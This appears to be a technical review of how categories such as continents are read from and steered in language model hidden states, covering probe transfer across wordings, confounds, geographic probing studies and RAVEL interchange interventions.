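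Hidden states don't form round clouds. With a within-class covariance Σ that is the same for both classes, the best new direction for reading is the LDA direction w′ = Σ⁻¹δ′, and the share kept becomes

uᵀΣw′ / √(uᵀΣu · w′ᵀΣw′).

The cosine between two directions can be weighted toward the dimensions in which the model's states vary most. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses such a cosine to predict a probe's AUROC on data from a new distribution. The ordinary cosine ignores this variation, so its value can be quite different.

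A near-perfect AUROC under a new wording is weak evidence that the direction has stayed the same, because AUROC barely changes with rotation when the classes are far apart. For Gaussian classes with equal spread, it equals Φ(d′/√2). A 60° rotation that reduces d′ from 4 to 2 lowers the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.92, which a test would probably reveal. In the earlier illustration, the classes were ten standard deviations apart. The same rotation would reduce that to five, and the AUROC would still be 0.9998. The effect on steering would be much larger, since a push of 4 units along the old direction would move the state only 2 units along the new mean difference and about 3.5 units perpendicular to it, changing whatever else the model represents there.

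Under the additive model, changing the template moves every state by the same vector. This shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount, so their ranking, and therefore the probe's AUROC, stays the same. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) trained probes on Yes/No questions and tested them without retraining on two formats with lettered answers, over ten wordings. A lightly regularised logistic probe scored 0.79 on the Yes/No format but 0.69 and 0.62 on the lettered ones, so the change of format was not purely additive. With very heavy regularisation, which brings the probe's weights close to the class-mean direction, the scores were 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80.

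The difference probably arises because the lightly regularised probe relies on details of the within-class spread, which changed more with the format than the mean difference did. Good performance on the old format also did not show which probe would transfer best. The AUROC on Yes/No questions was still at its peak of 0.84 at a setting where the scores on the lettered formats had already dropped to 0.79 and 0.75.

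### Confounding

A direction can also fail because it includes an unrelated feature that happened to correlate with the category in the fitting data. Suppose the African and Asian countries used for fitting differ on average by 4 units in a continent feature and by 3 units in the rarity of their names. The mean difference is (4, 3), so the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the class means are 5 units apart along it. Among new countries whose names are equally rare on average on both continents, the class means are only 3.2 units apart, and variation in rarity adds to the spread within each class. This looks like a 37° rotation, although the model's representation of continents has not changed.

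Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound of this sort. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include words related to fishing, and sorted the instructions into five topics. One version of the fitting data kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They fitted steering directions on each version, then had a language model rate the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

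When the direction was the class mean minus the average of all class means, the skew lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306. The direction's cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. Xenos and colleagues knew the topic labels, so they could remove the topic direction, and the score was then 0.583.

Their own method doesn't use the topic labels. For each class, it computes the scatter, a matrix that records how far the class's states lie from the overall average in every direction. It subtracts a multiple of the other classes' average scatter from the target class's scatter, keeps the leading axes of the result, and projects the mean difference onto them. This removes directions along which the other classes vary as much as the target, as they would along a topic. The projected direction had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic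 and scored 0.543.

The experiment tests steering when the examples are chosen unevenly, and it does not vary the wording of the prompts. It shows how completely a mean difference can follow a confound. The repair also requires other classes in which the confound varies, and enough examples to estimate the scatter, a limit that Xenos and colleagues acknowledge. Two countries per continent would provide little data for that estimate.

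### Why a high cosine between wordings can mislead

To check whether the direction rotates between wordings, one can fit it separately under each wording and take the cosine between the two fitted directions. If both fits use the same few entities, the cosine can be close to 1 even when the directions consist mostly of noise.

Most of the error in each estimate comes from peculiarities of the countries used, and a country such as Kenya has much the same peculiarities under both wordings. The two errors are therefore nearly the same vector, which makes the estimates agree.

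The earlier illustration had a true difference of length 10 and a within-class variance of 400. Suppose 390 of that variance comes from differences between countries that persist across wordings, and only 10 from how each country varies with the wording. An estimate from two countries per class then has a squared length of about 100 + 390 + 10 = 500. Two estimates from the same countries under different wordings share the first two terms, so their cosine is 490/500 = 0.98. If each wording uses different countries, the estimates share only the first term, and their cosine is 100/500 = 0.20.

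| Countries per class | Same countries, true difference 10 | Same countries, no true difference | Different countries, true difference 10 | Different countries, no true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 |

When both directions are fitted on the same countries, their cosine is 0.98 even if the model does not distinguish the continents at all. Noël's cosine of 0.9995 is high for a similar reason: both directions came from the same framings, so both included whatever was particular to those framings.

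One remedy is to fit the second direction on different countries as well as a different wording. The other is to run the shuffled-label check with the same shuffled labels under both wordings. If the cosine is still 0.98 with shuffled labels, the original 0.98 is not evidence that the directions represent continents.

A few entries of the hidden state often have far larger means and variances than the rest, and they can dominate a raw cosine. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) therefore first divides each entry by its standard deviation. Only steering experiments can show whether a high cosine predicts successful steering.

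### Old and new wordings, old and new entities

To separate the causes of failure, one can fit the direction on one set of entities under one wording, then test it on all four combinations of old or new wording with old or new entities. The baseline, old wording with old entities, will nearly always look good, for the reasons given earlier about six points in thousands of dimensions. The pattern of results across the other three depends on what went wrong.

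| Problem | Old wording, new entities | New wording, old entities | New wording, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | No change | Accuracy falls, recentring restores it | Accuracy falls, recentring restores it |
| Rotation | No change | Separation shrinks, refitting restores it | Separation shrinks, refitting restores it |
| Noise or confounds from the fitted entities | Separation shrinks | Little change | Separation shrinks |

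The table treats rotation and entity noise separately. When both are present, all three combinations get worse, and the last usually worsens the most. Standard deviations are a better measure of separation than AUROC, which may already be at its maximum.

"Refitting" in the table means fitting a second direction under the new wording and testing both directions on the same held-out entities. The share kept is the old direction's separation divided by the refitted direction's. Without this comparison, a low score for the old direction could also mean that the new wording makes the category harder to read. If the refitted direction separates the classes well and the old one doesn't, the model still represents the category, but along a different direction.

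The questions have to be split by entity, so that no entity is in both the fitting set and the test set. If a random fifth of the questions is held out instead, a country such as Kenya can end up in both sets, with one wording in each, and the test will include entities that were used to fit the direction. The number of entities also limits how precisely the test can measure accuracy. If nine out of ten new countries are classified correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to over 99%, however many wordings each country appears in.

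A direction that tracks a confound can still pass all four tests if the confound also holds among the new entities. If the names of African countries are generally rarer in the model's training text than those of Asian countries, randomly chosen held-out countries will show the same pattern. The researcher has to choose exceptions to it, such as Egypt and Nigeria, whose names are common, and Bhutan and Brunei, whose names are rare.

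### How large the interaction is in practice

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses a two-way analysis of variance, which gives the share of explained variance that belongs to the interaction. Even when this interaction is a small part of the total variance, it can make the mean differences under two wordings perpendicular. Suppose two equally common classes have means 10 units apart and a variance of 400 within each class. The class difference then accounts for 25 units of variance. Suppose also that one wording moves the two classes 5 units each in opposite directions, at a right angle to the class difference, and that the other wording does the reverse. This interaction also accounts for 25 units, less than 6% of the total, but the mean differences under the two wordings are (10, 10) and (10, −10), which are perpendicular. A test should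 therefore compare the interaction between class and wording with the class difference itself.

Measurements from related settings suggest that interactions are not negligible. *Everyone Was Right* examines how a word's identity and its grammatical class combine in hidden states. The interaction was below 0.01 at layer 0 but rose to 0.05–0.24 in later layers, where the effect of class itself was about 0.04–0.10. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), the interaction between fact and task accounted for 21–23% of the variance in the log-probability of the correct answer in post-trained models. That figure is for outputs rather than hidden states, and switching tasks is a bigger change than rewording a question.

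Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how a change of prompt moves a whole set of states. They ran the same stories, passages or images through a model with two different questions and looked for a single map that turns the last-token states under question A into those under question B. They tried five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before:

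1. a translation, which adds the same vector to every state;
2. a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling;
3. a rotation with separate scaling of each axis;
4. any affine map, which can also mix dimensions freely;
5. a small neural network.

A translation, which is the additive model, leaves δ unchanged. The next three maps multiply δ by a fixed matrix, so a direction fitted on the old wording would have to be multiplied by the same matrix before use on the new one. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four fifths of the texts or images, then measured how much of the change between the two questions it explained on the rest.

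In three language models and three vision-language models, the translation explained the largest part of the change. The affine step added the next largest part, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis scaling and the neural network added little. Translation explained less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B, an older model, than in those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In general, the more complex parts of the change grew in the middle and late layers, where researchers usually look for categories.

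A large translation share doesn't guarantee that a mean difference will carry over, because the translation cancels out of δ and any change in δ comes from the remainder, however small that is. In one intervention, Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave a vision-language model a photograph and the question "What is 2+2?", then replaced the last-token state at one layer with a version mapped toward the question of how many people are in the image. After the translation alone, the model answered "two" for six of the seven example images. After a rotation with uniform scaling, it answered "zero" or "0" for two images without people and "five" for one with five. The translation had carried over the task of counting people but very little about the particular image. Across the models they tested, the affine map was the first of the five maps to come close to reproducing the arrangement of the states under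 question B, and the neural network came somewhat closer.

The questions in most of these pairs ask for different things, but Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested paraphrases, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,920 short stories that combine eight emotions with eight topics. Question A was "What topic is this text about?" and question B was "What emotion does this text express?" They wrote three paraphrases of B, fitted the maps from A to each paraphrase, and tested how well those maps predicted the states under the original B on stories not used for fitting. The maps did almost as well as maps fitted on B itself, except in the earliest layers. In the one vision-language model they tested, this held mainly in the deeper layers.

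The result supports the additive model for paraphrases, or at least shows that paraphrases are close together compared with the distance from a topic question to an emotion question. But the score is measured relative to that distance, which is large, so the directions of the differences between emotions could change considerably from one paraphrase to the next and lower the maps' scores by only a few points. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not run the direct test, which would be to fit an emotion direction on one paraphrase and apply it to another.

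Maps fitted on the emotional stories lost much of the translation's contribution in the deeper layers when applied to passages in various writing styles. Maps fitted on those passages transferred better to the stories. The average shift between two questions thus depends partly on the texts, which is a reason to estimate the recentring shift on the kind of entity that will appear in the test.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and in five others that ask about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge. They measured each word's movement by subtracting its state in the neutral template from its state in another. Each word moved in its own direction, whereas under the additive model all words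 would move by the same vector. The mean squared angle between a word's movement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, depending on the model and layer, or typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees.

Hu and colleagues conclude that no single vector captures how context moves words. They also cite the leading principal component, which explained only 7–15% of the variance in the directions of movement. But that variance is measured around the average movement, so it excludes the shift that all words share. Angles of 38 to 50 degrees between individual movements and the common direction imply that roughly 40–60% of a typical movement's squared length lies along that direction, whereas unrelated movements in so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular to it. Words therefore share a substantial shift, but their individual deviations from it are about as large.

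The five templates change what the model is told to think about, so they differ more than paraphrases do, and Hu and colleagues read the states at the word itself instead of at the end of a question. The deviations follow a pattern, which is the finding that matters most for mean differences. Abstract words deviated more from the common direction than concrete ones, with rank correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41 in four models. Words with many close neighbours in meaning deviated less. Deviations that depend on a property of the word cancel in a mean difference only if both classes have the same mix of that property. For countries, the amount of training text about each one could be such a property, and the mean difference would then change with the wording even if the fit included every country on both continents.

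## Place names: continents and coordinates read from hidden states

Each continent has thousands of named cities, rivers and buildings, so a study of place names can avoid the small samples that make a direction fitted on countries noisy. Most later work on the subject starts from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). That study looked for latitude and longitude rather than continents, so its results bear on continents only indirectly.

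### A world map from Llama-2

The list of 39,585 places comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and leaves out places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. It includes populated places, natural features and structures. It leans towards the English-speaking world, and it includes far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name after every layer. They then fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

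‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A is the hidden state for one place, and the matching row of Y contains that place's latitude and longitude. The penalty λ keeps the weights in W small. The two columns of W are the latitude and longitude probes.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on held-out places by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. At 60% of the models' depth, R² averaged over the two coordinates was 0.881, 0.896 and 0.911 for the three model sizes. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised R² by only about 0.02. When they plotted the predictions for held-out places in the largest model and coloured them by continent, the plot looked like a world map, with each continent's places mostly together.

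Earlier models gave much weaker results. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The predicted locations were off by 2,500–5,000 km on average, which is roughly accurate enough to identify the continent. Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, did about as well.

### Changing the words before the name

Gurnee and Tegmark also varied how they presented each name. Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before it made little or no difference to R² in the 70-billion-parameter model. Writing the names in capitals lowered R², and putting ten random tokens before them lowered it further, by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected.

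The additive model may explain the drop with random tokens. A fixed question adds roughly the same vector to every state, and a regression can absorb that vector in its constant term. Gurnee and Tegmark drew new random tokens for every place, so each state received a different vector, and these differences act as noise.

The researchers built a new set of hidden states for each prompt and appear to have fitted a new probe on each set, so this was probably not a test of whether a probe transfers between prompts. The similar scores show that the coordinates can be read linearly under both prompts, but the probe's directions could differ between them. The researchers also read the hidden state at the end of the place name rather than at the end of a question.

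### From coordinates to continents

A linear map of coordinates implies that continents have different class means. If w is the latitude probe, the gap between the average predicted latitudes of European and African places is

w · (μ_Europe − μ_Africa).

The true gap between the two continents is several tens of degrees. If the predictions are accurate, part of the mean difference must lie along w. But this fixes only one number about a vector with thousands of entries. The rest of the vector could reflect any other difference between European and African places.

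Places with similar coordinates can also be on different continents. Tarifa in Spain and Tangier in Morocco are less than half a degree apart in both latitude and longitude but on different continents, while Tangier and Cape Town are on the same continent but about 70 degrees of latitude apart. A direction that represents continents should separate Tarifa from Tangier and group Tangier with Cape Town, whereas a latitude direction would do the opposite. Average accuracy over thousands of places is a poor measure of how a direction handles such cases.

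Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a more basic problem with inferring from the map that the model stores coordinates. Suppose the hidden state contains only one entry per country, equal to 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. Probes that weight each entry by that country's average latitude and longitude will then put every place at the centre of its country. The map would look good, but the coordinates would come from the probes' weights, and the model would have stored only which country each place is in.

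To test this, they left out one country at a time, refitted the probe and predicted the positions of the places in that country. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 when the fit included some of a country's places to 0.164 when it included none. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the rest of the world but in the wrong absolute position.

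Country memberships alone can't explain this. The missing country's entry would be 0 throughout the fit, so its weight would stay at 0, and the probe would put all of that country's places at the same default position as any other unknown place. But the result could arise if the state also has one entry per continent. With France left out, the other European countries would still give the "Europe" entry a weight, and French places would land near the middle of Europe, which is in the right direction but not their correct position. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore called the result weak evidence and noted that a hierarchy of membership features could still produce it.

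Another of their experiments suggests that the model has a feature for Europe. They searched Llama-2-7B for neurons (single units of the feed-forward network) whose weights resembled the probe's directions, and set one such neuron to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. In five of the ten contexts where next-word prediction worsened most, the correct next word was "Europe". One of these described Mount Etna as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". The loss in the Etna example rose by 1.97, so the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value, if the loss uses natural logarithms as usual. A list of the ten worst contexts doesn't show what the neuron does in ordinary ones, or whether the model has similar neurons for other continents.

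### The same map from word vectors

Hidden states may contain information about where places are simply because text does. People mention Dallas and Austin together in sentences about Texas, so the two names acquire similar associations. Barenholtz (2026) asks how much of the probes' success such associations can explain in *World Properties without World Models*, which he published in March 2026 and revised heavily in October.

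The revised version uses Gurnee and Tegmark's places and their split into fitting and test sets. Barenholtz averaged the static (fixed) vectors of the words in each place's name, then fitted the same kind of ridge probe to these averages. On the test places the vectors covered, the R² averaged over latitude and longitude was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText, which also uses parts of words. Llama-2-7B's published score is 0.88.

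Much of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous names. An averaged word vector for "Dallas County" is the same for the one in Iowa and the one in Texas. Wikipedia2Vec avoids this by learning a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, and so for each particular place. For places that had such a vector, Wikipedia2Vec did about as well as the language model Pythia-2.8B, whose R² was 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude. Llama-2-7B did better, at 0.89 and 0.90. The comparison favours Wikipedia2Vec in one respect, because it is trained on the encyclopedia that supplied the places and is given the place each name refers to. Barenholtz therefore presents the result only as proof that associations can contain this much information.

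Gurnee and Tegmark had dismissed earlier word-vector studies because they covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. The first version of Barenholtz's paper was open to the same objection about size, with 272 cities. It reported that deleting the parts of the GloVe vectors linked to six kinds of words, including country names and climate terms, cut the R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.27. The revision drops that analysis and uses a longer list of cities. On that list, deleting the part linked to country names lowered R² for latitude by only 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched random words. Deleting the part linked to climate words lowered it by 0.019. The word vectors therefore do encode location, but not just through a few obviously geographical groups of words.

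An untrained network can provide a similar baseline. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe on a trained transformer predicted the coordinates of held-out Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988. When the transformer had random weights, the R² was still 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude.

### How word counts produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the map in word vectors comes from. Methods such as Word2Vec learn from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The vectors they produce approximately capture the main axes of a table with the entries

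M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) ),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

If the entry for two place names depends only on the distance between the places, the word vectors' coordinates along their main axes vary across the map like waves. The axes with the most variance have the longest waves. Along a line of places, the first axis separates one end from the other, and the next separates the middle from both ends. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these waves, which can approximate latitude or longitude, and using more axes improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for r axes and evenly spaced places on a two-dimensional grid that wraps around at its edges, a bound on the squared error falls roughly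 as 1/√r, so halving the bound takes about four times as many axes.

Real places are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the expected waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, using only the distances between them. The results broadly matched the patterns in word vectors, text-embedding models and a language model's hidden states.

Word vectors may reflect geography even without direct pairings of place names. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two month names from the statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach", whose use also depends on the season, supplied the missing information. The researchers expect the same of geography, where many ordinary words are more common in texts about some regions than others. If so, the vector for Kenya could lie near the one for Tanzania even if no sentence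 mentioned both.

Transfer tests on continents can't rule out a direction that reflects only the associations of a country's name. Those associations are present under every wording, and countries on the same continent, such as Kenya and Ghana, share many of them. Such a direction might separate the continents just as well when the question is about something else. Fitting the same direction on static vectors of the country names would show how much of the separation requires a language model. Barenholtz recommends such a comparison for any probing result, along with examples in which a place's described location conflicts with what its name suggests.

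### Holding out a whole continent

If the map depends on features shared by the countries of a continent, it should fail on a continent whose places were left out of the fit. Barenholtz tested this on five continents, the smallest being Africa with 2,406 places and the largest the Americas with 9,953. He fitted probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, using layer 19 for Pythia and Llama.

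The table gives the median errors in degrees for GloVe and the two language models. The last row is for a random split, in which every continent appears in both the fitting and the test sets.

| Held-out continent | Latitude, GloVe | Latitude, Pythia-2.8B | Latitude, Llama-2-7B | Longitude, GloVe | Longitude, Pythia-2.8B | Longitude, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 32.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |
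| Americas | 19.1 | 18.9 | 26.6 | 141.9 | 142.3 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 76.9 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 | 38.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 | 45.4 | 54.4 | 168.2 | 181.0 | 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 | 5 | 3 | 34 | 13 | 8 |

All three maps fail, as does the one from Word2Vec, whose errors are similar to GloVe's. Over the five held-out continents together, R² is −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe. A negative R² means that always guessing the overall average would have been better. Llama's longitude error for Africa is half of GloVe's, but its errors for the Americas are larger than GloVe's.

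The size of the errors suggests that when a continent is missing from the fit, the probe predicts locations for its places near the average of the others. Many American places lie near 90° west, so an error of about 150° puts them near 60° east, which is probably close to the average longitude of the remaining places on the list. A similar rough calculation works for Oceania and for Europe's latitude. A membership code would produce this pattern, because the missing continent gets no weight of its own and the predictions for its places fall back towards the average.

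A continuous map could fail in the same way. If hidden states vary across the world in waves, as the theory of Karkada and colleagues implies, a weighted sum that follows longitude closely over the fitted area may not follow it elsewhere. The Americas and Oceania lie at the two ends of the longitude scale, so predicting them requires extrapolating beyond the fitted range. The two explanations are hard to tell apart using places, because the continents in the middle of the scale are also nearest the average.

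Years of death better distinguish a graded scale from a set of separate categories. Barenholtz held out whole periods from Gurnee and Tegmark's list of historical figures. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2-7B had a median error of 97 years, about the same as the 101 years it had over all figures in a random split, even though this period lies centuries after the average for the remaining figures. For deaths after 1814, beyond the fitted range, the error was 337 years. A code made only of separate periods could not fill the gap this well, so the hidden states contain a graded scale for time that the probe can interpolate but not extend. It is still unknown whether the same holds for places.

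The test is only partly relevant to continent directions, because computing a class mean for Africa requires African examples. A direction fitted on some African countries has to work for African countries left out of the fit. Gurnee and Tegmark's country test is closer to that situation, and its result was better.

### What word associations leave over

Barenholtz also removed information from the hidden states step by step and fitted a new probe each time. He first subtracted what a linear map could predict from the country, which is roughly the same as subtracting each country's mean. He then subtracted what GloVe vectors could predict beyond the country. As a control, he kept the first step but in the second removed random directions carrying the same amount of variance. The last column of the table shows how well the probe orders places within their own country, measured as a correlation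 for latitude and longitude.

| Llama-2-7B hidden states | R², all places | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and GloVe part removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country and random part removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

The fall in R² to almost zero is not very informative by itself, because subtracting country means removes most of the variation in position from any code, including a perfect map. The correlations within countries are more informative, because a perfect map would still give a correlation of 1. The probe trained on the complete states orders places within a country poorly, probably because its weights mostly fit the much larger differences between countries. A new probe trained after those differences are removed does considerably better.

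Removing the GloVe part then lowers the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while the random control leaves them at 0.54 and 0.52. The 95% intervals for the difference exclude zero for both coordinates. Word associations therefore account for some of the ordering within countries, but a larger part remains. Barenholtz stresses that every representation orders places poorly within countries and that Llama's advantage lies mostly in finding the right country. That is true of probes on the complete states, but 0.55 is well above what country membership alone would give. The remaining part is not necessarily a map, since averaged GloVe vectors are a crude summary of word associations and a better summary might explain more of it.

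Adding the GloVe vectors to the complete hidden states left R² unchanged at 0.88, so Llama-2-7B's hidden states already contain whatever information the vectors provide about the coordinates. Barenholtz did not test the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, which may generalise better.

### Whether the model uses the map

Barenholtz limits his conclusion to decoding. A model can use a structure that comes from word statistics, and Karkada and colleagues expect models to do so. The objection that nobody had shown this for places predates Barenholtz's paper. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Gurnee and Tegmark that correlations with location are no substitute for a map. He quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who noticed that the pair's plot put several North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis proposed asking the model for the distance from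 one of those cities to a correctly placed one. He was confident that the answer would not reflect the misplaced position, which would mean that the model wasn't using the map.

Davis's question is a good one, though an error in the plot may come from the probe. He also complains that longitude runs from −180° to 180° without joining up, but this is a property of the scale that Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict. Because the scale doesn't join up, Barenholtz's table can contain an error of 181°, which is impossible on a globe.

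Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, trained some of their probes to minimise the distance on a sphere between predicted and true positions, which separated countries more clearly in GPT-Neo. To test whether GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, both with fewer than 2 billion parameters, use this location information, they edited the hidden states for a city so that a probe's prediction moved closer to the city's true position. After these edits, a classifier that reads the country from the last layer was more accurate, and so was the model's own prediction of the country as the next word. Edits that moved the probe's prediction away from the true position made both less accurate.

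These edits show that later layers respond to something the probe reads, but that may not be a position. If the probe works out coordinates from which country a place is in, moving its prediction towards France strengthens the feature for France, and the model will name France more often without using coordinates. The models are also small and old, and the distances between their states for different countries matched real distances only weakly, with average rank correlations of about 0.2.

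*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a continuous map on other grounds. Coordinates could be read from models fine-tuned with locations supplied as continuous vectors at least about as well as from models that received the locations as text. Word co-occurrence alone would not predict this. But the fine-tuning supplied those locations, so the result is little evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text. Testing whether a model has a separate feature for continents would require changing a city's continent in the hidden state and checking that its country stays the same.

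## Cities in RAVEL: continent against country

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for edits that change one attribute of a city, such as its continent, and leave the others alone. Continent and country are especially hard to separate, because a city's country determines its continent. A direction that separates Asian from European cities may therefore represent countries, languages or locations. A model could answer every continent question by first identifying the country.

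### How countries enter a continent direction

Suppose that a city's hidden state is the sum of a continent part g, a country part f and a remainder that averages out. The mean difference between Asian and European cities is then

μ_Asia − μ_Europe = (g_Asia − g_Europe) + (f̄_Asia − f̄_Europe),

where f̄ is the average country part over the cities in the fit. The second bracket is generally not zero, so the mean difference can separate the continents even if g does not exist.

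How much the second bracket matters depends on the mix of countries. Suppose, as an invented example, that the two continent parts are 4 units apart and each country adds its own vector of length 6, perpendicular to the continent parts and to every other country's vector. With 20 countries per continent and equally many cities in each country, the country parts make up 18% of the squared length of the mean difference. If half of the Asian cities are Chinese and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19 countries, that share rises to 41%. Averaging within each country first, and then across countries, avoids this imbalance by giving each country in a continent equal weight.

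Even a balanced average leaves an ambiguity. The average of all Asian country vectors is the same for every Asian city, so one could count it either as part of the country vectors or as part of g. A researcher can't tell which description is right from hidden states alone, and has to change part of a state and observe which answers change.

### Cities, templates and splits

RAVEL covers five types of entity. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Of the 150 templates for cities, some are plain sentences such as "Paris is in the continent of" and others are fragments of structured data with an empty continent field. Some begin with solved examples. Huang and colleagues add sentences from Wikipedia that mention a city without prompting for any of these attributes.

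The main experiments used Llama-2-7B and the 800 cities and 90 templates on which the model was most accurate. Its average accuracy on them was 97.1%, so the results are for cities about which the model usually answers correctly.

Huang and colleagues split the benchmark in two ways. One split divides the cities at random into 50% for training, 25% for development and 25% for testing, and uses the same templates throughout. The other divides the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and keeps the cities the same. Neither split combines new cities with new templates. The random division also puts cities from the same country in both the training and test sets, so a method that has learned only which country each city is in can still do well on new cities.

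### Putting part of Tokyo into Paris

The test itself is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of one hidden state with the matching part of another. To test a candidate subspace for continent, Huang and colleagues run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the hidden state at the last token of the city's name, at a chosen layer. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and stop at the same layer. If the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors that span the candidate subspace, the edited state for Paris is

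h′ = (I − WᵀW) h_Paris + WᵀW h_Tokyo.

The component inside the subspace now comes from Tokyo and the rest from Paris. With a single direction u, the edit reduces to h′ = h_Paris + (u · h_Tokyo − u · h_Paris) u. If Paris has coordinate −2 and Tokyo has +2.5, the edit adds 4.5 units along u. Unlike steering with a fixed strength, it always gives Paris a coordinate that occurs in a real state.

The model then continues from the edited state. If it outputs "Asia", the subspace carries information that the model uses for continents. The same edit on "People in Paris speak" should leave the output as "French".

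The cause score is the percentage of city pairs in which the target attribute changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the percentage of pairs in which a non-target attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all non-target attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two. An edit that does nothing scores almost 100 for isolation and, if the two cities differ in the target attribute, almost 0 for cause, so its overall score is about 50.

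A perfect continent edit would make the model place Paris in Asia but still in France. If later layers always worked out the continent from the country, no edit to the city's representation could do this. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the model stores continent separately, but a failed one could mean that the method is poor or that the model has no separate continent feature.

### Scores in Llama-2-7B

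Huang and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing what to exchange, none of which uses class means:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes along which the states vary most, and a classifier then selects the axes relevant to the attribute.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A classifier selects the features.
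- A relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) looks for a small subspace whose removal prevents a linear classifier from reading the attribute.
- Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which of the state's individual numbers to exchange.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by making the intervened model give the desired new answer.
- MDBM and MDAS are versions of DBM and DAS that are also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged.

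The table gives the scores in per cent, first for new cities and then for new templates.

| Method | Continent, cause | Continent, isolation | Country, cause | Country, isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 45 / 46 | 33 / 28 | 59 / 53 | 36 / 31 |
| SAE | 15 / 29 | 83 / 66 | 70 / 75 | 40 / 29 |
| RLAP | 21 / 21 | 89 / 86 | 56 / 85 | 38 / 22 |
| DBM | 70 / 59 | 66 / 59 | 71 / 66 | 45 / 38 |
| DAS | 86 / 85 | 67 / 59 | 84 / 89 | 30 / 18 |
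| MDBM | 68 / 56 | 73 / 65 | 73 / 68 | 59 / 51 |
| MDAS | 69 / 65 | 92 / 87 | 66 / 71 | 83 / 71 |

DAS changes the continent most often, but it also changes other attributes. When Huang and colleagues exchanged the continent subspace that DAS found, the time zone changed in 62% of cases. This is partly due to the answer format, since many time zone names include the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

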